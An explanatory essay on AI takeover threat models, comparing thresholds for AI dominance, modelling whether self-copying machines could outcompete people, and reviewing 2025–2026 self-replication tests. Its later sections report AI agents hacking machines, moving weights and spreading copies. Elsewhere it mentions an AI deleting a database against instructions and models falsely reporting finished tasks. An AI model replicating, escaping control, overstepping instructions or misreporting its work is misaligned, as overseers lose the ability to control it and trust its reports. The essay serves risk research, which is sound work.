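In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes planning as central. He is concerned with systems that have three properties.

Carlsmith defines an AI system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together. Carlsmith says this condition does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI.

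Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does this. Writing a business plan on request is not enough to show that a language model does it too, because the model may not be using the plan to achieve anything.

An AI system has strategic awareness if it models the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

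Carlsmith adds the last two properties because he thinks an AI that has them can actively oppose people, not just harm them by accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. By the logic of instrumental convergence, a capable agent that understood its situation might try to keep power and defeat attempts to take it away. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats this argument as representative of the theories in which the danger comes from agents.

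Carlsmith intends his capability condition to be closer to necessary than sufficient for danger, so he does not claim that every system that meets it is dangerous. He doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient. Accordingly, in 2021 he thought it about 65% likely that people would be able to build these systems affordably by 2070, but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at only about 5%. He raised the second estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

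For an AI without general intelligence, the awareness condition is the hardest to meet. It requires models that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated", and so involves some of the generality that the capability condition leaves out. A superb hacking system might know nothing about governments or off switches. But a person could supply what the system lacks. A dictator with such a system would already have the plans and the political understanding, although the dictator would then be the one seeking power.

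### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Karnofsky's argument that AIs no cleverer than people could win by outnumbering them and working together depends on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Once developers have finished training a model, they can use the same computers to run copies of it:

number of copies = computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year

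Karnofsky used estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. On those figures, its makers could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then find ways to run on less computing power and earn money to rent more computers, which might quickly raise their number into the billions.

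In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call this kind of advantage "supernumerosity". They contrast it with "supercapability", or extreme skill at tasks that help in gaining power.

Karnofsky's argument shows that superhuman ability may be unnecessary, but not that breadth is, because he assumes that each copy can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer. This breadth lets the copies divide up the work of a whole society, with some earning money while others do research or recruit human allies. A hundred million copies of a chess program would still only play chess. Large numbers might help a narrow system at a task where many attempts are useful, such as searching for security flaws, but the system would then need a way to turn those flaws into lasting control.

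### Grading the loss of control

The most recent of these proposals replaces a single threshold with a scale. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, reviews 130 works and finds 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It grades such events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

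The mildest grade of loss of control is "Deviation", which covers minor harm that people can easily contain, such as when an AI deleted a company's database against instructions. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The line between these two grades is about $1.4 billion of damage, a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security threshold adjusted for inflation. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the main example is human extinction.

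Only 12 of the 40 scenarios gave enough detail for an estimate of the economic cost. Stix and colleagues classed eight of these as Bounded and four as Strict. They placed each one on a scale from 0 to 100 by the formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Extinction, at a notional cost of $550 trillion, scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, a $1.4 billion event still scores 62, although extinction costs almost 400,000 times as much.

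The method's weakness is that it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. A terrible event that ends in a day and a milder one that nobody can stop can therefore look the same on the graph, and the difference between them is essential to judging dominance. The report also sets aside human disempowerment as too uncertain to assess, so it has no clear place for a future in which machines hold the Earth's resources and people survive without those resources.

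The scheme does not identify dangerous machines in advance either. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could cause a loss of control, or at what level. They recommend that governments focus for now on where people deploy AI, what it can access and what it has permission to do.

### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Requires agency? | Requires breadth? | Requires irreversibility? | Requires a single system? | Testable before deployment? |
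|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | No | No, though breadth is one way to qualify | No | No | Partly: job skills yes, effects on history no |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes | No | Probably, since domination has to last | No, a group could hold it | No, it depends on the opposition |
| Major strategic advantage | No | No | No | No | Partly, by comparing abilities with defences |
| Crucial capabilities | No | No | No | No | Largely, once people know which abilities to test |
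| Carlsmith's three properties | Yes | Some, for strategic awareness | No | No | Partly, though planning may be hard to detect |
| Karnofsky's numbers argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the defeat is to be final | No, it requires a population | Partly: skills yes, coordination no |
| Graded loss of control | No | No | Only for the Strict grade | No | No, it grades outcomes |
| Prepotent AI | No | No | Yes | No | No |

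Several systems together could cross any of these thresholds, so testing models one at a time could miss a danger. The easiest thresholds to test are also the least useful for predicting permanent control. An auditor can test whether a model can design a virus, but the result won't show whether the model could hold the Earth's resources afterwards.

### A system that copies well and plans badly

A hypothetical program illustrates the differences. It breaks into computers better than any security team can defend them, installs a copy of itself on each one, and moves on to the next. It has no knowledge of governments and plans no further ahead than its next target. Within days it has slowed most of the world's computers to a crawl, and people need months to clean them.

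This program is nowhere near AGI, but it has a crucial capability because its attack beats the existing defences. Whether it has a major strategic advantage depends on how many people it could kill. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that struck in 2017, infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care, yet Sotala knew of no cyberattack that had directly killed anyone. Ten million deaths would probably require a long failure of power, water or food supplies. The same program might therefore have a major strategic advantage in a world that runs entirely on networked computers, but not in one that keeps manual backups.

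It has no decisive advantage, since it can't use the computers it occupies to make anyone do anything. Having many copies doesn't help, because they all have the same single skill. It would count as transformative only if the damage changed history, for instance by making people give up computer networks for good. On the Apollo scale it is a Bounded loss of control, assuming the damage exceeds $1.4 billion. It isn't prepotent, because people can switch the machines off and wipe them.

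Carlsmith's criteria also exclude the self-copying system. It may have advanced capability, since his list includes hacking, but it lacks the planning and awareness he also requires. Carlsmith argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and won't try to keep that power when people intervene. That reasoning is weakest for a self-copying system, which gains resources with every copy whether or not it seeks anything. He recognises that computer viruses and self-replicating machines are a closer comparison than radioactive waste, but sets them aside because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

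A hypothetical physical version of the copier builds itself from common minerals, runs on sunlight and spreads faster than armies can destroy it, but plans no better than the original. If it covered the land and people died out, it would be transformative and prepotent, it would have had a major strategic advantage, and the event would be a Strict loss of control. It would still not meet Carlsmith's criteria. It would arguably have no decisive strategic advantage either, because Bostrom's concept describes an agent in a position to rule, and this machine has no aims. The two thresholds designed around agents would therefore exclude a machine that had killed everyone. How serious that gap is depends on whether a machine that plans so badly could outcompete people for the world's resources.

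## Can a less intelligent competitor win a contest for physical resources?

Organisms without brains have often taken resources from more intelligent ones, and a machine could in principle do the same. But a machine must obtain whatever it needs to keep copying itself, and people currently supply nearly all of that.

### The virus argument

Critch and Krueger base their case for replication speed on a comparison with a virus. A virus takes apart an animal's cells to get material for copies of itself, and the animal may die as a side effect. To do this, the virus only has to get past the immune system. Critch and Krueger point out that it need not be "generally more intelligent" than the animal in any natural sense.

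The comparison shows that something simple can destroy something far more complex. It is a worse guide to the fate of a whole species, because viruses kill individuals much more often than they wipe out species. A virus that kills its hosts quickly has less time to reach new ones. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it because rabbits that lived longer spread more virus. The rabbits had also begun to evolve resistance, and Australia still has plenty of them.

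Immune systems also learn. An infected animal makes more of the cells that recognise the invader, so its defence grows during the illness and is usually quicker if the same invader returns. Humans also have defences that rabbits lack, such as quarantine and vaccines, which they used to eradicate smallpox.

A disease can still wipe out a species if it can survive in another host. The chytrid fungus attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Some species carry it without much harm, so it survives while more vulnerable species disappear. Biologists have linked it to the presumed extinction of about 90 species, though others dispute the count. An AI that runs on human-built power stations is like a virus with only one host, because it would fail soon after human society did. A machine that needed only sunlight and common rock would be more like the fungus, because the collapse of human society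 wouldn't slow it down.

### Invasive species and human industry

Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, suggested comparing rogue AI to an invasive species after rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This comparison fits a contest for resources better than the virus comparison does, because an invader can usually live without the species it displaces.

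The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and destroyed most of the island's native forest birds, including the Mariana crow, which belongs to one of the cleverest families of birds. The snake succeeded by climbing trees at night and eating eggs and chicks, not by outwitting the crow, and Guam's birds had no defence against such a predator. The crow survives on the neighbouring island of Rota, which the snake has not colonised. Humanity as a whole has no comparable refuge, although it can at least recognise a new threat and discuss what to do about it. Famous invasions are also a biased sample, because most species people carry to new places never become serious pests.

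Some of the best evidence that brainless competitors can win comes from critics of the idea that AI might cause extinction. Plants diversified rapidly in the late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They use the example to deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. This is a fair objection to some arguments about superintelligence, but it also means that humans can't count on their intelligence to protect them.

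Critch and Krueger also mention that animals cannot contend with the expansion of human industry. This comparison supports their case for technological autonomy more than their case for replication speed, because humans are the more intelligent side. It does show that displacement seldom involves a fight, since people cleared most wild animals from farmland by ploughing it. It also shows that a species can be abundant without controlling anything, as with cattle, whose total weight exceeds that of humans.

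Evolution might partly make up for a lack of intelligence. Machines that can't plan their way around a defence might still evolve past it if their copies vary and the defence destroys only some of them. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a warning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that any imperfect control on AI reproduction would select for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that the warning overstates how close such evolution is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that he agrees uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, and they appeal to the precautionary principle.

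A lot depends on whether the copies vary. Darwinian evolution needs replication, heredity, variation and selection, but ordinary software copies itself exactly, so something must introduce variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure whether a system meets these conditions. They praise the distinction between "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystems", where people don't.

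### Growth against removal

A simple equation describes a population of machines that copy themselves while people destroy them:

d*N*/d*t* = (*r* − *k*)*N*

Here *N* is the number of machines, *r* is the rate at which each one copies itself, and *k* is the rate at which people remove them. The population grows only while *r* exceeds *k*. If *r* is 0.5 a day and *k* is 0.2, it grows at 0.3 a day and doubles about every 2.3 days. If people raise *k* to 0.6, it halves about every seven days.

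Neither rate measures intelligence, though intelligence can change both. People would presumably use theirs to raise *k*, and the simple equation leaves out how hard that can be. It assumes that they always destroy the same fraction of the machines, however many there are. Suppose instead that they can destroy at most *H* machines a month:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN* − *H*

Suppose *N* machines replicate continuously at a monthly rate *r* per machine, and people destroy *H* machines a month. The population shrinks if *N* is below *H*/*r* and grows if it is above. If the machines double monthly and people can destroy 1,000 a month, the threshold is about 1,440 machines. The same people could eliminate a population of 1,000 machines but would lose to 2,000 of the same design.

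Defenders can also improve. Let *k* start at zero and rise by a fixed amount *g* each month. The machines multiply until *k* catches up with *r*, and by then they have completed this many doublings:

doublings before the peak = *r*² ÷ (2*g* × ln 2)

Because *r* is squared, machines that copy twice as fast complete four times as many doublings before the same defence catches up. If the machines would double monthly without opposition, and the defence takes a year to catch up, they complete six doublings and multiply 64-fold. If they copy twice as fast, the defence takes two years to catch up, and they complete 24 doublings and multiply almost 17-million-fold, unless they run out of material first.

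A fairly small advantage in copying speed can turn a nuisance into a catastrophe when the defence improves at a steady pace. This is the best argument for Critch and Krueger's emphasis on replication speed.

### Who wins in the long run

Growth in nature usually stops because material runs out. Gut bacteria can double every twenty minutes in good conditions, and at that rate a single cell's descendants would outweigh the Earth within two days, but they run out of food first.

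Ecologists describe competition for limited resources with the Lotka–Volterra equations. Let *M* be the size of a machine population and *H* now the size of the human economy, with both measured by the energy they use:

d*M*/d*t* = *r*ₘ*M* [1 − (*M* + *aH*)/*K*ₘ]

d*H*/d*t* = *r*ₕ*H* [1 − (*H* + *bM*)/*K*ₕ]

*K*ₘ and *K*ₕ are the carrying capacities, the size each side would reach if the other were absent. The competition coefficients *a* and *b* measure how much each side limits the other's growth. If *b* is 2, one unit of machine activity uses as much of the humans' carrying capacity as two units of human activity would.

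To find the long-run result, one asks whether each side could grow from a tiny population while the other was at full size. A few machines can grow in a world full of people if *K*ₘ is greater than *aK*ₕ. A few people can recover in a world full of machines if *K*ₕ is greater than *bK*ₘ. This gives four outcomes:

| | A few humans could recover | A few humans could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **A few machines could grow** | Both survive | Machines displace humans |
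| **A few machines could not grow** | Humans displace machines | Either side could win |

The growth rates *r*ₘ and *r*ₕ do not appear in either condition. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and *K*ₕ is 100. If *K*ₘ is 50, the machines die out even if they copy themselves a thousand times faster than the human economy grows. If *K*ₘ is 200, they eventually displace people even if they grow more slowly.

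Growth rates affect how long the contest takes, and they can affect who wins if either side could. Even then, a few machines competing with a full-sized human economy would decline in number, however fast they could copy themselves. Faster copying could help them win only if they started in large numbers or if something like a nuclear war had already reduced the human economy.

To win, a machine that copies itself quickly also needs a high carrying capacity, meaning that it can run on plentiful resources, and it has to take those resources from people faster than people can take them back. This is consistent with Critch and Krueger, because by their definition a machine that people can stop in time lacks the capability. But their definition makes it easy to overlook the requirements other than speed.

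The model understates the danger from a fast copier in two ways. It treats *a*, *b* and both capacities as fixed, but people would try to change them, for instance by cutting off the machines' power, and faster copying would leave them less time to do so. The model also assumes that resources renew themselves, but a machine that rapidly stripped the soil or poisoned the water could ruin humanity and then die out itself.

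### Taking from the weakest first

An AI might also take resources that people already hold. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) worked out when a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would take everything. His model is a "jungle economy", which he takes from Piccione and Rubinstein, where anyone can seize all the property of anyone weaker.

Gans ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. A person of strength *s* holds resources *f*(*s*). The AI starts with no strength and no property, and reaching strength *y* costs it *c*(*y*). It chooses *y* to make its net gain as large as possible:

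net gain = (everything held by people weaker than *y*) − *c*(*y*)

The AI begins by robbing the weakest people and uses what it takes to build the strength to rob the next. This works only if the first step requires no resources. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI would start by persuading people or trading with them.

The AI takes everything if each further step gains more resources than it uses, or *f*(*s*) > *c*′(*s*) at every level of strength. The AI must also always have a use for more resources, because a machine designed to make only a thousand paperclips might stop early. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly across strengths from 0 to 1. If reaching strength *y* uses 40*y*² units, even the last step yields a net gain and the AI takes all 100. If it uses 100*y*² units, the steps stop yielding a net gain halfway. The AI then takes 50 units from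 the weaker half of humanity and none from the stronger half, and uses 25 of those units to build its strength.

Gans writes about a superintelligent AI, but this part of his model requires only strength, a desire for resources and a series of profitable steps. It supports the idea that a limited system could start with easy targets and move on to harder ones.

However, Gans assumes that people can't form coalitions. An AI slightly stronger than the strongest person can then rob each person in turn, even though together they might easily beat it. The stopping test for prepotence assumes nearly the opposite, that everyone agrees to resist, so an AI that won in Gans's jungle might not be prepotent. Real people are somewhere in between, since they have armies, police and alliances but often do nothing when someone else is robbed. The model also assumes that using force uses up no resources,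 which is rarely true.

Gans then offers a reason why a superintelligent AI might not seek power. Suppose an AI can improve only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in it. An AI built to make paperclips would then face the same danger its human creators faced. The specialist would use all the resources to gain more power and leave none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI would never switch it on.

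This result is clever, but it isn't very reassuring about less intelligent machines. The paperclip maker leaves the specialist off because it predicts what the specialist would do. A system that couldn't predict this might switch the specialist on anyway. The specialist would also be unnecessary if a system could strengthen itself directly.

### Machines that build machines

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a complete copy of itself. This had seemed paradoxical because a machine that contains a full description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on without end.

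Von Neumann solved this by using one set of instructions in two ways. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever the instructions describe, a copier that duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, and a controller that runs the constructor and then the copier. The controller puts the copy inside the new machine, so that machine can reproduce too. Living cells use DNA in much the same way. Nothing in this process requires general intelligence. But von Neumann's machine found its parts ready-made, and a real one would have to mine and refine materials and manufacture the parts itself.

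A 1980 NASA study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tons would land there, process lunar soil with solar power and build a second factory in about a year. If each factory made one copy a year, there would be more than a thousand after ten years. The designers worried about "closure", the share of its own parts that the factory could make, and accepted that it might have to import a small fraction from Earth, such as computer chips. A factory that needs these imports stops growing if people stop sending them, even if it makes 95% of its own parts.

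Much smaller replicators could live on simpler ingredients. In 2000, Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the NASA study, examined the fear that microscopic replicators, which nobody has built, might eat all living matter. He calculated that they would need about 20 months if they copied slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, and that faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to detect. The catastrophe would still be possible under that limit, but it couldn't be both instant and undetected.

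In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimated that robots and factories based on current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. They thought nanotechnology might eventually shorten that time to days or weeks.

Binder (2026) reached a similar figure by another method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. *AI industrial takeoff*, the technical series behind the article, explains that once machines replace human workers, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. Binder found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he included the time it takes to build things. If it reinvested only half its output, it would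 double every 20 months.

The start would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second to take two. He doesn't think shortages of raw materials would stop the expansion. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would double closer to every two years.

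The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that growth would rise dramatically if machines could reproduce themselves through fully automated production, but they find that automating research alone might not have this effect. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his work. The forum member who reposted the interview objected that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

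A bigger problem with using these estimates here is that they assume general intelligence. Binder starts from AI that can do the cognitive work people do. His figures suggest that physical industry could reproduce itself quickly, but they don't show that a limited AI could run it.

### Chip plants, mines and repair crews

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a test of whether machines still need people. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes its chips, power stations and robots as well as its software.

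To keep running, the machines would have to repair their power supply and the buildings that house their computers. To grow, they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Copying software doesn't remove the need for any of this work. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* (Wright, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that AI able to spread itself between household devices may be months away. Such an AI would still depend on factories to make the devices.

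An AI might know how to do all this and still not be self-sufficient, because nobody has given it the robots. Cotra thinks companies would automate their supply chains soon after they became able to. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

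Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is about robots' bodies. Lee thinks that robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and that they break too easily. A human body can work for decades and heal from a cut finger, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week will never pay for itself. Cotra thinks robots are not very useful today mainly because the AI controlling them is poor. If she is right, better AI would make existing robot bodies much more useful.

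They also disagree about know-how. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

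The last few human jobs might be hard to eliminate. Cotra suggests that a civilisation of millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the last 1% of each task has to happen in a particular place. If a robot gets stuck in a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be there to deal with it. Binder is less worried. He argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, they could move out of the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But this works only if people cooperate, and people fighting an AI could refuse to do the remaining task.

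Self-sufficiency is therefore harder for a limited AI than copying. Cotra says that long-term survival would take "a very broad array of very extreme capabilities", including inventing new technology when old materials ran out. An industrial machine that could do all that would probably be close to AGI. A simpler machine could survive without these capabilities only if it needed very little, as an alga needs only sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. Cotra imagines AI eventually running inside microscopic machines of this sort, but she expects AI to invent them first, so even a simple machine that competed successfully might have a very intelligent designer.

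### From one gigawatt to twenty terawatts

Suppose that somebody, or some AI, did build self-sufficient machines, and that they began with one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 20,000 times as much. The number of doublings needed to match it is:

log₂(20,000) ≈ 14.3

How long this takes depends on the doubling time. If the machines grow at a constant rate:

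| Doubling time | Time to reach 1 terawatt | Time to reach 20 terawatts | Share people must destroy each month to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 14 months | 50% |
| One year | 10 years | 14 years | 5.6% |
| Five years | 50 years | 71 years | 1.1% |

Starting size matters less than one might expect. Machines that began with one kilowatt, enough to run a small heater, would need only 20 more doublings to reach the same size as machines that began with a gigawatt.

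Exponential growth also looks harmless for most of its course. After seven doublings, about half the total, the machines use less than 1% as much energy as people do. Anyone who waited for the machines to reach 1% before acting would have fewer than seven doublings left.

Regulators approved the first well-tested COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast. In the same time, machines that doubled monthly would have come to use two terawatts, a tenth of what humans use. People would then have about three months left to deploy whatever they had developed, and they would have to destroy more than half the machines every month to reverse the growth.

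If the machines doubled in number every year, governments would have time for a slower response. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, countries agreed on a treaty in 1987, and rich countries had largely stopped making the chemicals responsible by 1996. An equally fast response to the machines would also finish when they had reached about two terawatts. That might be soon enough, since destroying 6% of them a month would then begin to shrink their numbers. But the ozone treaty is one of the most successful ever made, and it was opposed by chemical companies rather than by machines that might defend themselves.

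If the machines doubled every five years, people would have decades to respond. Politics would then be a bigger obstacle than speed, because people might come to depend on the machines or never treat them as an emergency. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

Binder and Forethought estimate that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. Doubling every month would probably require a new kind of technology, closer to biology than to a car factory. Using 20 terawatts would not by itself amount to dominance, because the machines might draw it from deserts and oceans that people hardly use, and people could keep everything they hold now.

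### Would dependence protect people?

Richards and colleagues think that physical limits make human extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely. They argue that one species usually drives another to extinction by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these. People provide AI's energy, raw materials and chips. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and keep humans alive, since it would need them as much as humans need oxygen-producing plants. Richards and colleagues therefore think cooperation is more likely than competition.

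They accept that an AI might decide it didn't need people if machines ran every mine, ship, power station and chip plant. But they write that "data centers do not build themselves," and they think the path to such an economy would be long and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a program could take over the physical world soon after escaping onto the internet. It also explains why the speed at which software can be copied is little guide to how fast it could gain resources. The objection is less reassuring about the longer term. Humans depend on plants for oxygen, yet they control most of the world's fertile land and decide which plants live there. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI could similarly have robust control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

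The opportunities to intervene also help only if people use them. Binder expects strong pressure to keep automating, because a country that allowed automation would become much richer than its neighbours within a few years. He argues that even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and at least one would want to.

The objection is weakest against machines less intelligent than people. Richards and colleagues assume a superintelligence would recognise that it needs humans, but a virus can kill the host it depends on because it cannot recognise that dependence. A crude self-copying machine could wreck the power grid that keeps it running in the same way. The machine would then stop too, so it would not have dominated anyone, but people would still have lost the grid.

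## How well can AI systems copy themselves today?

In laboratory tests, AI systems have copied themselves from one computer to another, and some of the copies have then made their own copies. Some of these systems need only one graphics processor, the type of chip used for most AI work. But nobody was defending the computers in these tests, and the copies ran on hardware that people built and paid to power.

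### What a working copy needs

Any computer can duplicate a file of model weights, but the file does nothing on its own. To make a working copy, an AI system has to load the weights onto suitable hardware, start the software that runs them, and connect them to a harness, the program that lets a model issue commands and receive the results. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts self-replication as successful only if an AI system creates a separate, running copy that functions as the original does.

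A copy needs more than this to survive outside a laboratory. For the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents, researchers divided autonomous replication into four parts:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
- obtaining the weights, which may involve getting them out of a company's protected servers
- running the weights on new hardware
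- persisting, meaning keeping access to that hardware and staying out of human control for long periods

Failure at any one part can stop the whole process. If a system had an independent 50% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts, only one attempt in sixteen would succeed. But a program can keep trying, and a population of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before people remove it. At one success in sixteen, 17 attempts per copy would be enough.

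How hard each part is depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of the leading closed models are stored on their developers' servers, so a closed model would have to steal its own weights before it could run anywhere else.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, whether a system can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Most experiments measure capability, because the researchers tell the system to copy itself. A criminal could give the same instruction, so a model that can copy itself may be dangerous even if it has no inclination to do so.

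### The tests of 2025

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built 32 AI systems by connecting 32 language models to the same harness. In each of ten trials, they asked each system to copy itself into a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer, and gave it the credentials to get in. They didn't explain how to do this, and they deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. Most of the smaller models had 40 minutes and the larger ones two hours. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running at the end and answered a greeting.

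Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, and the two best each succeeded in seven of ten trials. One model with only about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three of ten. This sample is small and compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, but it shows that a model of this size can copy itself.

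These systems' weights were already on the machine, the researchers provided the new hardware, and nobody tried to remove the copies. So the experiment mostly tested the third part on the list, running on new hardware.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the same task and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests failed to bring out everything the models could do, but they couldn't check, because the companies hadn't published enough about their harnesses. In tests like these, only a success is conclusive, since a system may fail just because the researchers gave it poor tools.

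RepliBench covers more of what a system would need to copy itself in the real world. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, though the institute's summary also gives the number of tasks as 65. The tasks include renting computers, moving model weights past security measures and setting up copies across a network. The institute tested seven leading models in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

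The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when researchers used the hardest variants. These scores are generous, because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time reaches 50% on this measure:

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They were much worse at getting model weights past realistic defences and at setting up copies that would last. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, so they would have struggled to use the ordinary financial system without human help. The AI Security Institute expected this barrier to weaken soon, because better image generators came out just after the tests.

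According to the institute, a model that fails RepliBench's separate tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but passing them all doesn't show that it could put them together. The scores may also understate some models' abilities, because some reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, and others detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

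### Copies that make copies

In 2026, two groups tested whether AI systems could take over machines they had no permission to use, copy themselves there and continue from the new machine.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade Research, tested three successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The researchers left out runs in which a model refused the task, which were few for these models. The other runs went as follows:

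| Model | Release | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

The oldest model gained control of the target every time, but it usually failed to move a huge file and get it to run. The newest model had largely mastered these later steps, which accounted for all the improvement.

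The researchers had the Claude models copy an open-weight model called Qwen instead of themselves, because Claude's weights were on Anthropic's servers. Several Qwen models copied their own weights, and one with 27 billion parameters succeeded in a third of its runs on a single graphics processor. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave this model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next, and then the researchers stopped it.

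The repeated trials give no reason to expect that every copy could make another at that pace, which would produce about a million copies within 18 hours. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again leaving out refusals. With one try at each step, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts.

The targets were also deliberately weak. Each had a known flaw and no layers of defence, and the researchers told the model which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding suitable targets would probably be the main bottleneck in the real world, because few servers on the internet both have the right chips and are easy to take over.

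A group led from the University of Toronto ran a longer experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). They released a program on a sealed test network of 33 machines and left it alone for a week, then repeated this 14 times. The program used an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or about 62% of the network, and its longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

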